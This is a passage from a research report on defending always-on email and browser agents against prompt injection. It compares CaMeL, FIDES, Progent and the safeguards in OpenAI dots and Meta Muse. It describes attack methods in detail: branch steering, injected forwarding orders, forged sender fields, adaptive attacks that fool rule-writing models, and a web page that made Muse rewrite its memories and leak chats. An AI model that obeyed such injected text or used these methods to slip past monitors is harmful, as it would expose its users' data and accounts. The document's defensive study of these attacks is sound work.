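A hostile sender can choose which branch of the plan runs, which researchers call branch steering. The sender can cause a false label, a false calendar proposal or a bad draft, but cannot make the assistant forward, delete or pay anything, because no branch includes those actions.

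This is stricter than a rule about who may receive what. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an injected email that tells an agent sorting the morning's mail to forward messages from the finance team. The proposed system checks the forwarding step against the user's normal permissions and blocks it if the user may not send such messages outside the company. That check might have allowed the October invoice fraud, which sent nothing outside the victim's company. The program above has no forwarding step, so it would have blocked the fraud.

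The draft reply is still the riskiest output, but the quarantined model receives only the message and the user's free times. The draft therefore cannot reveal a contract or a login code unless the sender already knew it. The `free_times()` function must return only times. If it also returned the titles of calendar entries, the draft could reveal private meetings, and the model could read text from other strangers.

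Dongol's proofs offer a way to judge whether such a plan leaks information. In one example, a user authorized an agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker then obtains the calendar through an injected email that doesn't request one. Dongol doesn't count this as a leak, because the attacker could have obtained it with an honest request. If the injection also makes the agent include a password reset code, that is a leak, because no honest request would have produced the code. By this test, a standing instruction determines what any stranger may learn. If the user added the company's price list to the data for drafts, anyone who asked a question might receive prices, unless the user reviewed the draft or a policy limited who could read the list.

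A program that runs every morning is also worth checking thoroughly before its first run. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts a CaMeL program into a model of all the paths it could take and checks them against rules. A rule might require that no path sends a direct message to an untrusted recipient, or that approval always comes before a certain action. If a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject a safe program, and checks that depend on actual values must wait until the program runs. The early check mainly avoids wasted work when a request is one-off, but for a standing plan it could cover a year of daily runs.

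Reusing the plan also saves tokens. Tallam and Miller suggest storing safe plans for common requests, such as summarizing an inbox. The quarantined model would still have to read all forty messages. They estimate that reading ten messages could take over ten seconds, which may be too slow for a chatbot but hardly matters for a summary scheduled for six in the morning.

A stored plan can become outdated, however. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an action the user authorized last week may no longer be permitted today. For example, a plan that sends sales figures to a colleague every Monday should stop when the colleague leaves the company. CaMeL checks its policies at every tool call, so it could catch this, but only if somebody has removed the colleague from the list of readers. Nobody is available to approve exceptions during an overnight run, so the assistant has to hold any blocked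 action until morning, and strict policies could leave the user with a long list to review.

### When the message has to decide the action

The plan above can handle meeting requests because the user expected them. It has no branch for less predictable messages, such as the client's request for the March figures without the returns, or a manager's to-do list. The steps needed to handle these messages depend on what they say. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from untrusted data.

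This problem can arise even when the request is explicit. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. If Bob's email only links to a document with the details, a program written in advance may have no step for opening it. The program may also proceed without checking that its search found the right Bob.

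A planner can try to anticipate more situations. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where even a cookie banner can disrupt a plan. Their programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. About half of each plan was fallback steps that did not run. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and did better when it could make several attempts. Every added branch also gives an attacker another path to choose. The researchers found that deceptive page elements could lead the agent to a malicious site through steps the planner had written for an ordinary obstacle.

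Alternatively, the system can revise the plan when it gets stuck. The planner then needs to know what went wrong, and a free-text explanation could contain an attacker's words. *Kaer* (2026), a design for groups of agents that may include a malicious one, restricts failure reports to fixed templates. A revised plan cannot change completed steps and must satisfy all of the system's policies. A mail assistant could similarly select "the details are in a linked document" from a fixed list of reports, and the planner could add a step to open the document. An attacker could still trigger a false report, so no report on the list should lead the planner to add a dangerous step.

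The simplest solution is to leave the decision to the user. In the morning, the user reads the client's email and types "send her the March figures without returns", which is a trusted request that CaMeL can plan from. If the user instead taps to accept a suggestion that the quarantined model wrote, the stranger's words can become the request, as they could in PARE. The assistant could avoid this by building its suggestions from fixed parts, with the file chosen from the user's folders and the recipient from their contacts. The user would still have to notice if the assistant picked the wrong file.

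### Reviewed, reusable workflows

Geambasu and colleagues object to asking a model to write a safe program within seconds. Ordinary software goes through design, testing and a gradual release, and they regard a program written on the spot as a prototype. One user's request rarely justifies that much work, but many people ask assistants for the same few things. The researchers therefore propose an AI Workflow Store, a shared collection of tested programs.

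A team of AI agents would write each workflow, attack it and improve it, and human experts could review the result. The user's assistant would then match a request to a stored workflow. If none existed, the team would build a general version that others could use later. For example, a workflow for booking what Bob recommended by email could also serve someone whose friend recommended a hotel on WhatsApp.

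Geambasu and colleagues' main example starts with an incoming email, as an ambient agent does. A model classifies each message and, if the message recommends a place to stay, extracts the booking details. If the link leads to a trusted booking site, the mail program displays a button, and the booking code runs only when the user clicks it. If an attacker misleads the classifier, the result is a misplaced button. The extracted details could still be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that an inbox full of such buttons might be annoying.

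This approach suits the morning-mail assistant because people make the dangerous choices either before the message arrives or after they have read it. The evidence for it is thin, though, because the paper describes no working store and relies on two untested hypotheses: that AI teams can produce more reliable workflows, and that enough users will share them to cover the cost.

Attackers could also target a store by trying to get a workflow with a hidden flaw accepted, or by making a fake one look like the best match for a common request. A popular workflow could harm more people than a program that an assistant writes for one user. Combining workflows adds risk, because workflows that pass tests separately may be unsafe together.

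The proposal leaves open what the assistant should do when no workflow fits. It could refuse, wait for a new workflow, or improvise like an ordinary agent while the team builds one. Improvising would be a poor choice for unattended mail, because if a message's content helped determine the match, a sender could reach the unprotected agent by writing something that fits no workflow.

### Products that use parts of the design

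Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, now works at the AI Sequrity Company. The company writes in *single vs dual llm* that it started from the Dual LLM architecture to build secure agents; better-known products have borrowed less from that architecture.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a checker for the AI agent in Google's Chrome browser that was partly inspired by CaMeL. The checker is a separate model that receives a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered web content, and it blocks actions that don't serve the user's goal. Google Cloud lists it as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. But the model that plans the actions still reads web pages, so an injection can change the plan, and whether the resulting actions are blocked depends on the checker's judgment.

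Agentic Workflows, a feature of the software project site GitHub, comes closer to using a plan written once. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows* dates the feature's public preview to June 11, 2026. A user describes a recurring chore, such as sorting new bug reports, and GitHub compiles the description into a workflow with fixed permissions. The workflow then runs on a schedule or in response to events, much like an ambient agent.

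The agent inside the workflow reads strangers' text but can only propose changes. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), separate software checks the proposals after the agent finishes. It allows only the kinds of change the workflow's author chose, enforces limits such as three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run, and removes secrets. The workflow therefore sets the permitted kinds of change before the agent reads anything, but the agent decides what to propose after reading. The system, as GitHub describes it, also does not track the source of each value. A hostile bug report could therefore lead to a misleading comment if the workflow allows comments.

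## FIDES and Progent: checking every action against labels or rules

CaMeL needs a complete program before the agent reads anything, so it handles unexpected messages badly. FIDES and Progent let the agent choose its steps as it works, and check each tool call just before it runs. Narisetty and colleagues trace this kind of check, called a reference monitor, to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which required a monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. FIDES, from Microsoft, checks calls using labels attached to data, while Progent, a university project, uses rules about tools and their arguments.

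### Two labels on every piece of data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives each piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the secrecy part lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

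FIDES can apply two policies before a tool call. The integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as creating a calendar event, only if everything that led to it was trusted. The secrecy policy allows information to be sent only to people who are allowed to read it. On its own, the secrecy policy limits what an injection can leak but doesn't prevent the injection.

FIDES cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the language model's output, so it treats all of them as influences and gives the output the combined label of the entire context.

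### Label creep in the morning mail

Suppose the morning-mail assistant puts everything it reads into one context. An email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, as in the researchers' tests.

| What the assistant has read | Is the context trusted? | Who may receive what it writes next |
|---|---|---|
| The standing instruction | Yes | Anyone |
| Plus an email from Alice | No | Alice and the user |
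| Plus an email from the bank | No | The user |
| Plus 38 more emails | No | The user |

As under Biba's rule, the assistant cannot add anything to the calendar after reading the first email. After the second, it is not allowed to answer Alice either, because the answer might contain something from the bank. This buildup of restrictions is called label creep. The assistant still has 38 messages to read, and it can already do little except report to its user.

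Only a new context lifts the restrictions. Starting one for each message would keep the bank's email out of the context used for Alice's reply. But Alice's email alone would still make its context untrusted, so the assistant could not act on her meeting request.

Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive approach, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. This could allow a reply to Alice that didn't depend on the bank's email, but Alice's email would still be untrusted.

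### Hiding text in variables

FIDES avoids label creep by keeping most untrusted text out of the context. It labels each field of an email separately, so the sender's address and the arrival time might be trusted while the subject and body are not. When an email arrives, ordinary software compares each field's label with the context's. It passes the planning model the fields that would leave the context's label unchanged. It stores the others in memory and gives the model only a name for each, such as `#read_emails_0.body`.

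FIDES builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, but hides a tool's result only when showing it would change the context's label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that an untainted planner allows more flexible control over where information may go.

The planner can pass a stored text to a tool by name, and the software fills in the text when the call runs. The decision to call the tool and each of its arguments therefore have separate labels. If the user asks to send a colleague a summary of three emails, the decision and the colleague's address are trusted, but the summary is not. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text.

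Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a message contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner queries a quarantined model, which can answer only "yes" or "no" to whether there is a request. FIDES records the type of answer in the label. A policy can then allow an action based on a yes-or-no answer, even though the answer came from untrusted text, because it carries at most one bit of information. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, and the calendar tool receives them without the planner reading them.

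This would suit the morning-mail assistant, which could sort forty messages using forty short answers. But Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. Only two of the benchmark's forty email and calendar tasks required the agent to see the data before choosing its steps, whereas almost all mail-sorting tasks do.

### What FIDES costs

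The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Application | No checks | Checks, nothing hidden | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows how label creep reduces task completion. Averaged over the four applications, checks cut completed tasks from 84% to 42%, and hiding text raised that to 50%. In travel, however, hiding text only made tasks harder, because many of the tools could run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing. With FIDES, o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 41%, which suggests that current models would see a smaller drop in completed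 tasks.

The checks provided the security. The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks off, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a hidden text and acting on it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, whether or not the agent hid any text. These counts exclude attacks that only changed text the agent passed along, so they don't cover misleading summaries.

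Like CaMeL, FIDES has side channels. If the agent answers meeting requests only when the user is free that day, a stranger who gets no reply can guess that the user is busy. Costa and colleagues accepted this because preventing it would mean blocking almost any visible action after the agent had read something private.

### When the label is wrong

These results depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That gives a clear baseline for an experiment, but a company installing FIDES doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

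In one test case, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's untrusted description from the model but showed the amount, which it had labeled as trusted. The model decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, but anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount, so outside the benchmark a stranger could use it to influence whether the password is changed.

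Email can also be mislabeled. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but a genuine colleague may forward a stranger's text. As in CaMeL, hostile text that a user pastes into a request counts as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that in FIDES's deployed form, data that someone forgot to label counts as trusted too. Treating such data as untrusted would be safer, but every forgotten label would then add to label creep.

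### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the tool call itself instead of the history of the data. A rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and a reminder of the user's request, so it can carry on with the task. Because Progent sits between the agent and its tools, developers can add it without redesigning the agent.

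For the morning-mail assistant, the rules might be:

```
allow read_mail
allow add_label   when label in [urgent, needs_reply, can_wait]
allow save_draft  when to in address_book
```

No rule allows sending, forwarding or deleting, so the assistant cannot do these things however many hostile messages it reads. Label creep doesn't arise, because the rules allow the same calls after forty messages as after none. But the rules can be too strict. A client who writes from a new address would get no draft reply, because that address isn't in the address book.

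Progent also cannot distinguish a call prompted by the user from one prompted by a stranger. If its rules had allowed the assistant to forward mail to colleagues, Progent would not have stopped the October invoice fraud. FIDES would have blocked the forwarding if the assistant had decided on it after reading the email.

### When a model writes the rules

Most users will not write rules for every request, so Progent has a model draft them. The model writes the first draft from only the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything untrusted. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, that draft alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

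Some tasks need more permissions partway through. In one example, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of the user's recent mail to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read more mail and post a message. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The legitimate list and the attack both arrive as email text, and the agent would need new permissions to follow either one.

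Progent has a model propose changes to the rules as the agent works. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they don't, Progent applies the change automatically. If they do, the change is an expansion and needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

With these updates, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones, so a model writing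 rules could easily allow the wrong tool.

The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent toward a different hotel. Progent cannot stop such attacks, because booking either hotel is a valid call.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that automatic updates may loosen the rules after the agent has read hostile text. The solver answers part of this objection by preventing any loosening without approval, but the morning-mail assistant's user is asleep and can't approve anything. If Progent refused all expansions overnight, Alice's to-do list would wait until morning. For routine mail, the user could review the rules once, when setting the standing instruction, and turn updates off.

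The solver also treats every narrowing of permissions as safe. A narrowing cannot give an attacker new powers, but hostile text could cause the model to remove a permission the assistant needs.

### The reproduction on a small model

In a June 2026 test with Qwen2.5-7B, Narisetty and colleagues confirmed that Progent lowered the success rate of standard attacks, to 4.2%. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as an approved part of the task, so that the model updating the rules would allow it. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

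That low figure may be due more to the attack than to Progent. The researchers suspect that making the instruction sound harmless to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it. On the Slack tasks, where the effect was clearest, the attack's success rate fell from 10.8% with the standard version to 4.2% with the adaptive one.

The averages also include the email and calendar tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a defense. In banking and Slack alone, the average attack success rate fell from 39% to 6%, and to 4% with the adaptive attack. In the email and calendar tasks, Progent reduced task completion under attack from 56.3% to 28.5% with no measured gain in security. It also increased model calls fifteenfold.

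The study left out travel tasks. Three repeated runs gave similar results, but they used the same few tasks and the same handwritten attack. Much of the lost utility may be because the small model also wrote the rules, whereas Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4o for that. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools based on checks of this kind, so it has an interest in a good result, though also in a realistic one. The researchers state that their test does not prove Progent secure against a stronger attacker.

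### Tasks that change along the way

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, which covers shopping, software projects and daily life, require this. Each task also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. This resembles real mail, where most instructions are legitimate.

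When nobody was attacking, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defense, 6.7% with Progent, and none with CaMeL. Progent did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 51.7% without a defense. None of the four models in the main comparison completed any tasks with CaMeL. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but attackers had little to hijack because the agents completed no tasks.

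Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's result to its fixed program. Progent's rule-writing model had trouble choosing permissions from larger sets of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked almost everything useful. The testers had told the agents to finish each task without asking for confirmation, as an overnight assistant would have to.

Configuration may explain some of the losses. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests in *AutoDojo* because it needs extensive policies for each application. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which also uses AgentDyn, notes that the released software for connecting Progent to the benchmark leaves rule updates off by default. Rules fixed at the start would fail on tasks designed to reveal their steps later, though Li and colleagues describe Progent as updating its rules during the task. Ma and colleagues also found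 large losses on AgentDyn, with both models they tested completing fewer than 7% of tasks under Progent.

### False data instead of false instructions

An attacker can also corrupt the data that the user's task depends on without changing the task itself. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, the July 2026 study that tested CaMeL against false data, calls this agent data injection. For example, an email tool returns the sender, subject and body as one block of text, separated by punctuation. If the body contains text that imitates this structure, the model may mistake that text for a trusted field, such as the sender's name. Unlike ordinary software, a model accepts punctuation that only nearly matches the real separators. The testers confirmed that this attack could make ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, name the wrong sender.

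*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports that GPT-5.2 without an added defense followed 0.2% of ordinary injected instructions, but 49.1% of false-data attacks succeeded against it. Progent reduced the false-data success rate to 22.2%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 86.5% to 81.4%. Progent helped when a rule constrained the argument that the attacker was trying to corrupt; otherwise, a permitted call went ahead with a false value.

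CaMeL's strict configuration was the only defense to stop all these attacks, but it completed just 36.5% of tasks. The normal configuration missed some attacks, and the testers traced these failures to an implementation bug that removed a value's label when the quarantined model extracted the value from a tool's output.

The study did not test FIDES, but the FIDES design should help because software can supply the real sender's address while the body stays hidden from the planner. The quarantined model could still extract a false value from the body, so a policy would have to require trusted data for any argument that matters.

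### Whether the checks would survive a determined attacker

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have evaluated checks outside the model mainly with static tests, which use attacks fixed before the defense existed. Model-level defenses also looked strong in static tests, until adaptive attacks defeated most of them. *AgentDojo* (2024) acknowledged that its attacks were relatively simple. Li and colleagues suspect that newer models have since been trained on its standard attack text, which would make the test even easier.

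Repeated attempts help an attacker less against these checks than against a filter. An attacker can reword a message until a filter accepts it, but if no rule allows sending email, Progent blocks every attempt to send one. The attacker has to get the rules loosened or reach the goal through permitted actions. This matters for an agent that reads strangers' mail every night, because attackers have many chances to try.

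Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the model that updates the rules. These raised attack success only slightly, to between 0.5% and 4.2% according to Narisetty and colleagues. AutoDojo, a harder and more independent test, has a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrite each injection over six rounds, telling it only how often each version succeeded. In attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections, rose from zero to 28.0%. Five of the ten defenses had stopped nearly all the standard attacks on that model, and AutoDojo raised attack success against all five except Progent.

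| Test of Progent | Agent's model | Attack | Attack success without → with Progent | Tasks completed without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Standard | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Standard, changing tasks | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
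| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive | 52.4% → 7.7% | Up to 7 points lost across models |
| *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* | GPT-5.2 | False data | 49.1% → 22.2% | 86.5% → 81.4% |

Ma and colleagues also grouped tasks by how much the user had left open. Against undefended GPT-4o-mini, standard attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request specified everything, and 87.5% when it left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An instruction to deal with the overnight mail is just as open. With Progent, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% in every group, often because its rules allowed only reading, which would also stop the agent from doing what such an open request asks. Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks they used were this open, so the evidence for such requests is limited.

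AutoDojo is still not the strongest possible test. Its attacker didn't know which defense it faced and had only six rounds. The researchers also developed the attacks against Progent rules written by a cheaper model than the one used in the final test, so attacks tuned to the final setup might do better. They left out AgentDojo's email and calendar tasks because agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Given this omission and the zero in Narisetty and colleagues' test, the two independent adaptive tests of Progent provide almost no evidence about email.

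Narisetty and colleagues propose next testing an attack that uses only permitted actions. The false-data attacks are similar, and they succeeded against Progent far more often than any injected instruction did. The evidence so far therefore favors checks outside the model when they forbid an action outright, but is much weaker when they allow the action and an attacker supplies the value. Banning the morning-mail assistant from sending, forwarding and deleting would be little inconvenience to its user, who wants to approve replies anyway. The user would still need to check the times and account numbers in its drafts unless those values had reliable labels.

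## OpenAI Dots and Meta Muse: the defenses in consumer products

Two always-on agents that launched in September 2026 can take many of the actions a cautious designer would forbid the morning-mail assistant to take. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse can send emails, book travel, fill out forms and make purchases for its user. OpenAI's dots can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. People want the agents because they can do these things, so neither company could simply ban the actions.

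### What the agents do unprompted

Muse came out on September 8. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes an agent that works in the background, starts other agents to help it, builds its own tools and edits itself. Users can connect it to their email, car, home, Instagram and Facebook, and it can run jobs on a schedule. A Mac version followed on September 17. It can access local files, messages, notes and the calendar with the user's permission, and it keeps running after the user closes its window. Sheasha, a vice president in Meta's AI division, writes that the developers had never given software their inboxes, calendars and a command line and let it run unattended, and that doing so "didn't always work out as planned".

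OpenAI announced dots on September 29. Its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". A user gives a dot a goal, and the dot keeps working on it between conversations. In an example from OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot prepares a presentation from data and customer feedback and updates the slides as new information comes in. Some of that information may come from strangers, and the user may not be watching when the dot reads it.

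Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to Columbus, who cites the research firm Sensor Tower. Fewer people were probably exposed through email, since not everyone who downloads an agent connects a mailbox to it. OpenAI distributed dots through existing subscriptions. On November 18, it made dots available by default in eligible company, university and healthcare workspaces unless an administrator had opted out. On December 2, it added subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its cheaper personal plan.

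### How OpenAI protects dots

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, Custom Rules, and a separate check before a dot acts.

The dot's workspace is its own computer, with a browser that runs on OpenAI's machines instead of the user's. If the dot opens a hostile page, the page has no direct access to files on the user's laptop. But the dot also uses this workspace to reach the user's online accounts, so the isolation protects those less.

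Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) draws on OpenAI's help pages to explain how this works. With the password manager 1Password, the user selects a saved login, checks the website's address and approves it. The user can also type a password into a form that passes it straight to the browser. Neither method gives the model the password, so a hijacked dot cannot reveal it. This protection does not cover a password that the user pastes into the chat or keeps in a document.

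After the sign-in, the dot can use the account until the session expires. An attacker who hijacks the dot during that time doesn't need the password. Hardy's compiler similarly had standing permission to write to the billing file.

Custom Rules let users set preferences for what a dot may do on its own. How well a rule resists an attack depends on what enforces it. Nothing in an email can change a rule against sending email without approval if ordinary software enforces it, whereas if the rule is only text in the model's context, whether the model follows it can depend on everything else the model has read.

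OpenAI sets some limits itself. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. OpenAI also designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. A program can easily block a tool called "send payment", but it may not detect that a button marked "Continue" on an unfamiliar website completes a purchase. So some of these limits probably rely on a model to recognize what an action will do.

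*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks the actions of Codex, its coding agent. Codex can read files and run commands freely inside a sandbox, but when it tries to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the action. In *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, OpenAI lists auto-review among the protections for the persistent agents it runs itself. If the check on dots works the same way, fixed code sends every action outside the sandbox to review, but a model decides whether to allow it.

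### How Meta protects Muse

Meta gives each user a virtual machine, a simulated computer in its data centers that stores the user's data and the credentials for any connected services. The agent runs there in a closed-off area that Sheasha calls the runtime cell, which has its own file system and limited access to the operating system. An agent that gained full administrator rights inside the cell would still have no special rights outside it. Meta put the credentials and the security services outside the cell because it expected the cell to process untrusted data.

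Sentinel, one of the services outside the cell, controls every interaction between the agent and the outside world, and Meta designed it so that the agent cannot override it. Columbus explains that Sentinel approves network access and any action in a connected service. Sentinel also adds the real credential to a request as it leaves, so the agent never holds the credential.

This arrangement resembles Willison's Dual LLM pattern in that a program fills in a value the model never sees. But Willison wanted to keep strangers' text away from the model with the tools, while Sentinel keeps the user's credentials away from a model that reads strangers' text. An attacker who hijacks Muse cannot steal the credential but may be able to make Muse use it. The same is true of OpenAI's password handling.

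Muse also uses other models and classifiers to check its main model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect prompt injections. Microsoft had a classifier for the same purpose, but the EchoLeak email got past it.

Sentinel serves as a reference monitor, like Progent and FIDES, because every outgoing action has to pass through it. How much it protects depends on what it checks. Blocking only outside addresses would have let the October invoice fraud through, but requiring approval for every outgoing email would have held the message until the user woke up.

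| Protection | Fixed code or a model's judgment? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dots: separate workspace | Fixed code | Access to the user's own computer |
| Dots: password handling | Fixed code, after the user approves | Theft of passwords |
| Dots: Custom Rules | Depends on whether software or the model applies them | What a dot does without asking |
| Dots: separate check | Probably a model's judgment | Harmful actions |
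| Muse: virtual machine and runtime cell | Fixed code | Access to credentials, other users' data and Meta's systems |
| Muse: Sentinel | Fixed code enforces the decision, which could rest on rules, a model or the user | Network access and actions in connected services |
| Muse: classifiers | A model's judgment | Injections that reach or influence the main model |

Both companies put barriers around an agent that reads untrusted content and takes actions, whereas CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern separate those jobs. Muse runs its tools in the same cell that processes untrusted data, and OpenAI describes a single dot that researches, creates and follows through on tasks.

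Like the action checks in the research designs, the barriers do not prevent biased advice, because a dot or Muse can write a misleading summary without an extra credential, network connection or tool.

### The flaws found in Muse

Most of the known flaws in Muse did not depend on hostile text. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that Meta's engineers found the earliest ones shortly before the launch, in the software that keeps virtual machines apart. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of their virtual machine and reach sensitive Meta databases. In an internal post, Meta executives wrote that the repairs began on August 27 and took several weeks, so they continued after Muse went on sale. Engineers reduced what the agents could reach inside Meta and restricted which network addresses they could use.

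An attacker has to run code inside a virtual machine to exploit such a flaw. A malicious customer could do this with their own Muse, but an attacker who hijacks someone else's Muse could in principle do it too, because Muse has a command line. A hostile message that would otherwise harm one user could then affect many. Meta's rewards for outside researchers reflect this difference in scale, with up to $300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

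On September 21, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in the Mac app that let malware already running on the user's computer capture the token that controls Muse. Wardle demonstrated this by using a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day, and David Singleton of Meta pointed out that the flaw could not be exploited remotely on its own. Wardle confirmed the fix but noted that an attacker could trick a user into running the first command. The attack bypassed Sentinel and the runtime cell by taking over the app the user controls Muse with.

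Another researcher used Meta's bug bounty program to report a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine and the personal information in it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information. Meta added a clearer safety warning to Muse in response. The warning may lead users to connect fewer accounts, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do with the accounts they have connected. An attacker could gain access to a virtual machine in several ways, so this case is not clear evidence of a danger from reading untrusted content.

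The clearest test of how Muse handles what it reads came in November, when NebuSec researchers disclosed a chain of flaws that began with a single malicious web page. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reports that the chain could expose a user's private conversations. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language *ИИ больше нельзя верить* ("AI can no longer be trusted"), adds that the page made Muse rewrite its own memories and that Sentinel did not intervene while conversations were sent to a server.

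The data must therefore have left by a route that Sentinel either did not control or permitted, as Microsoft's policy did in EchoLeak.

A hostile page can also attack the browser directly, without manipulating the model. Coverage of the NebuSec chain mentions Chromium, the open-source software behind Google's Chrome, so the browser may have been one of the weak points. If so, training the model to ignore injected instructions would not have been enough. An agent that opens pages unattended is also exposed to flaws in the programs that display them.

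The change to Muse's memory could matter for longer than the stolen conversations because, as with OpenClaw, a false entry might affect Muse's answers until somebody removed it. A user who suspected a false memory in a dot could not look for it, since OpenAI says that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT from sharing memories with the dot but does not erase what the dot already has. The user can delete the whole dot.

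### Outside tests of OpenAI's products

In OpenAI's own tests before the launch, automated email attacks on dots all failed, but human testers found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation. In November 2026, outside researchers got past Lockdown Mode, a stricter security setting in ChatGPT, and gained access to a user's entire chat history. They used pop-ups on a web page, so the weakness was again in the software around the model. OpenAI then fixed the flaw, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

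That attack was on ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that dots had the same flaw. Muse has a longer list of known flaws than dots, but that doesn't show it is less secure, because Muse came out three weeks earlier and Meta offers large rewards for finding its flaws.

### Approval by the user

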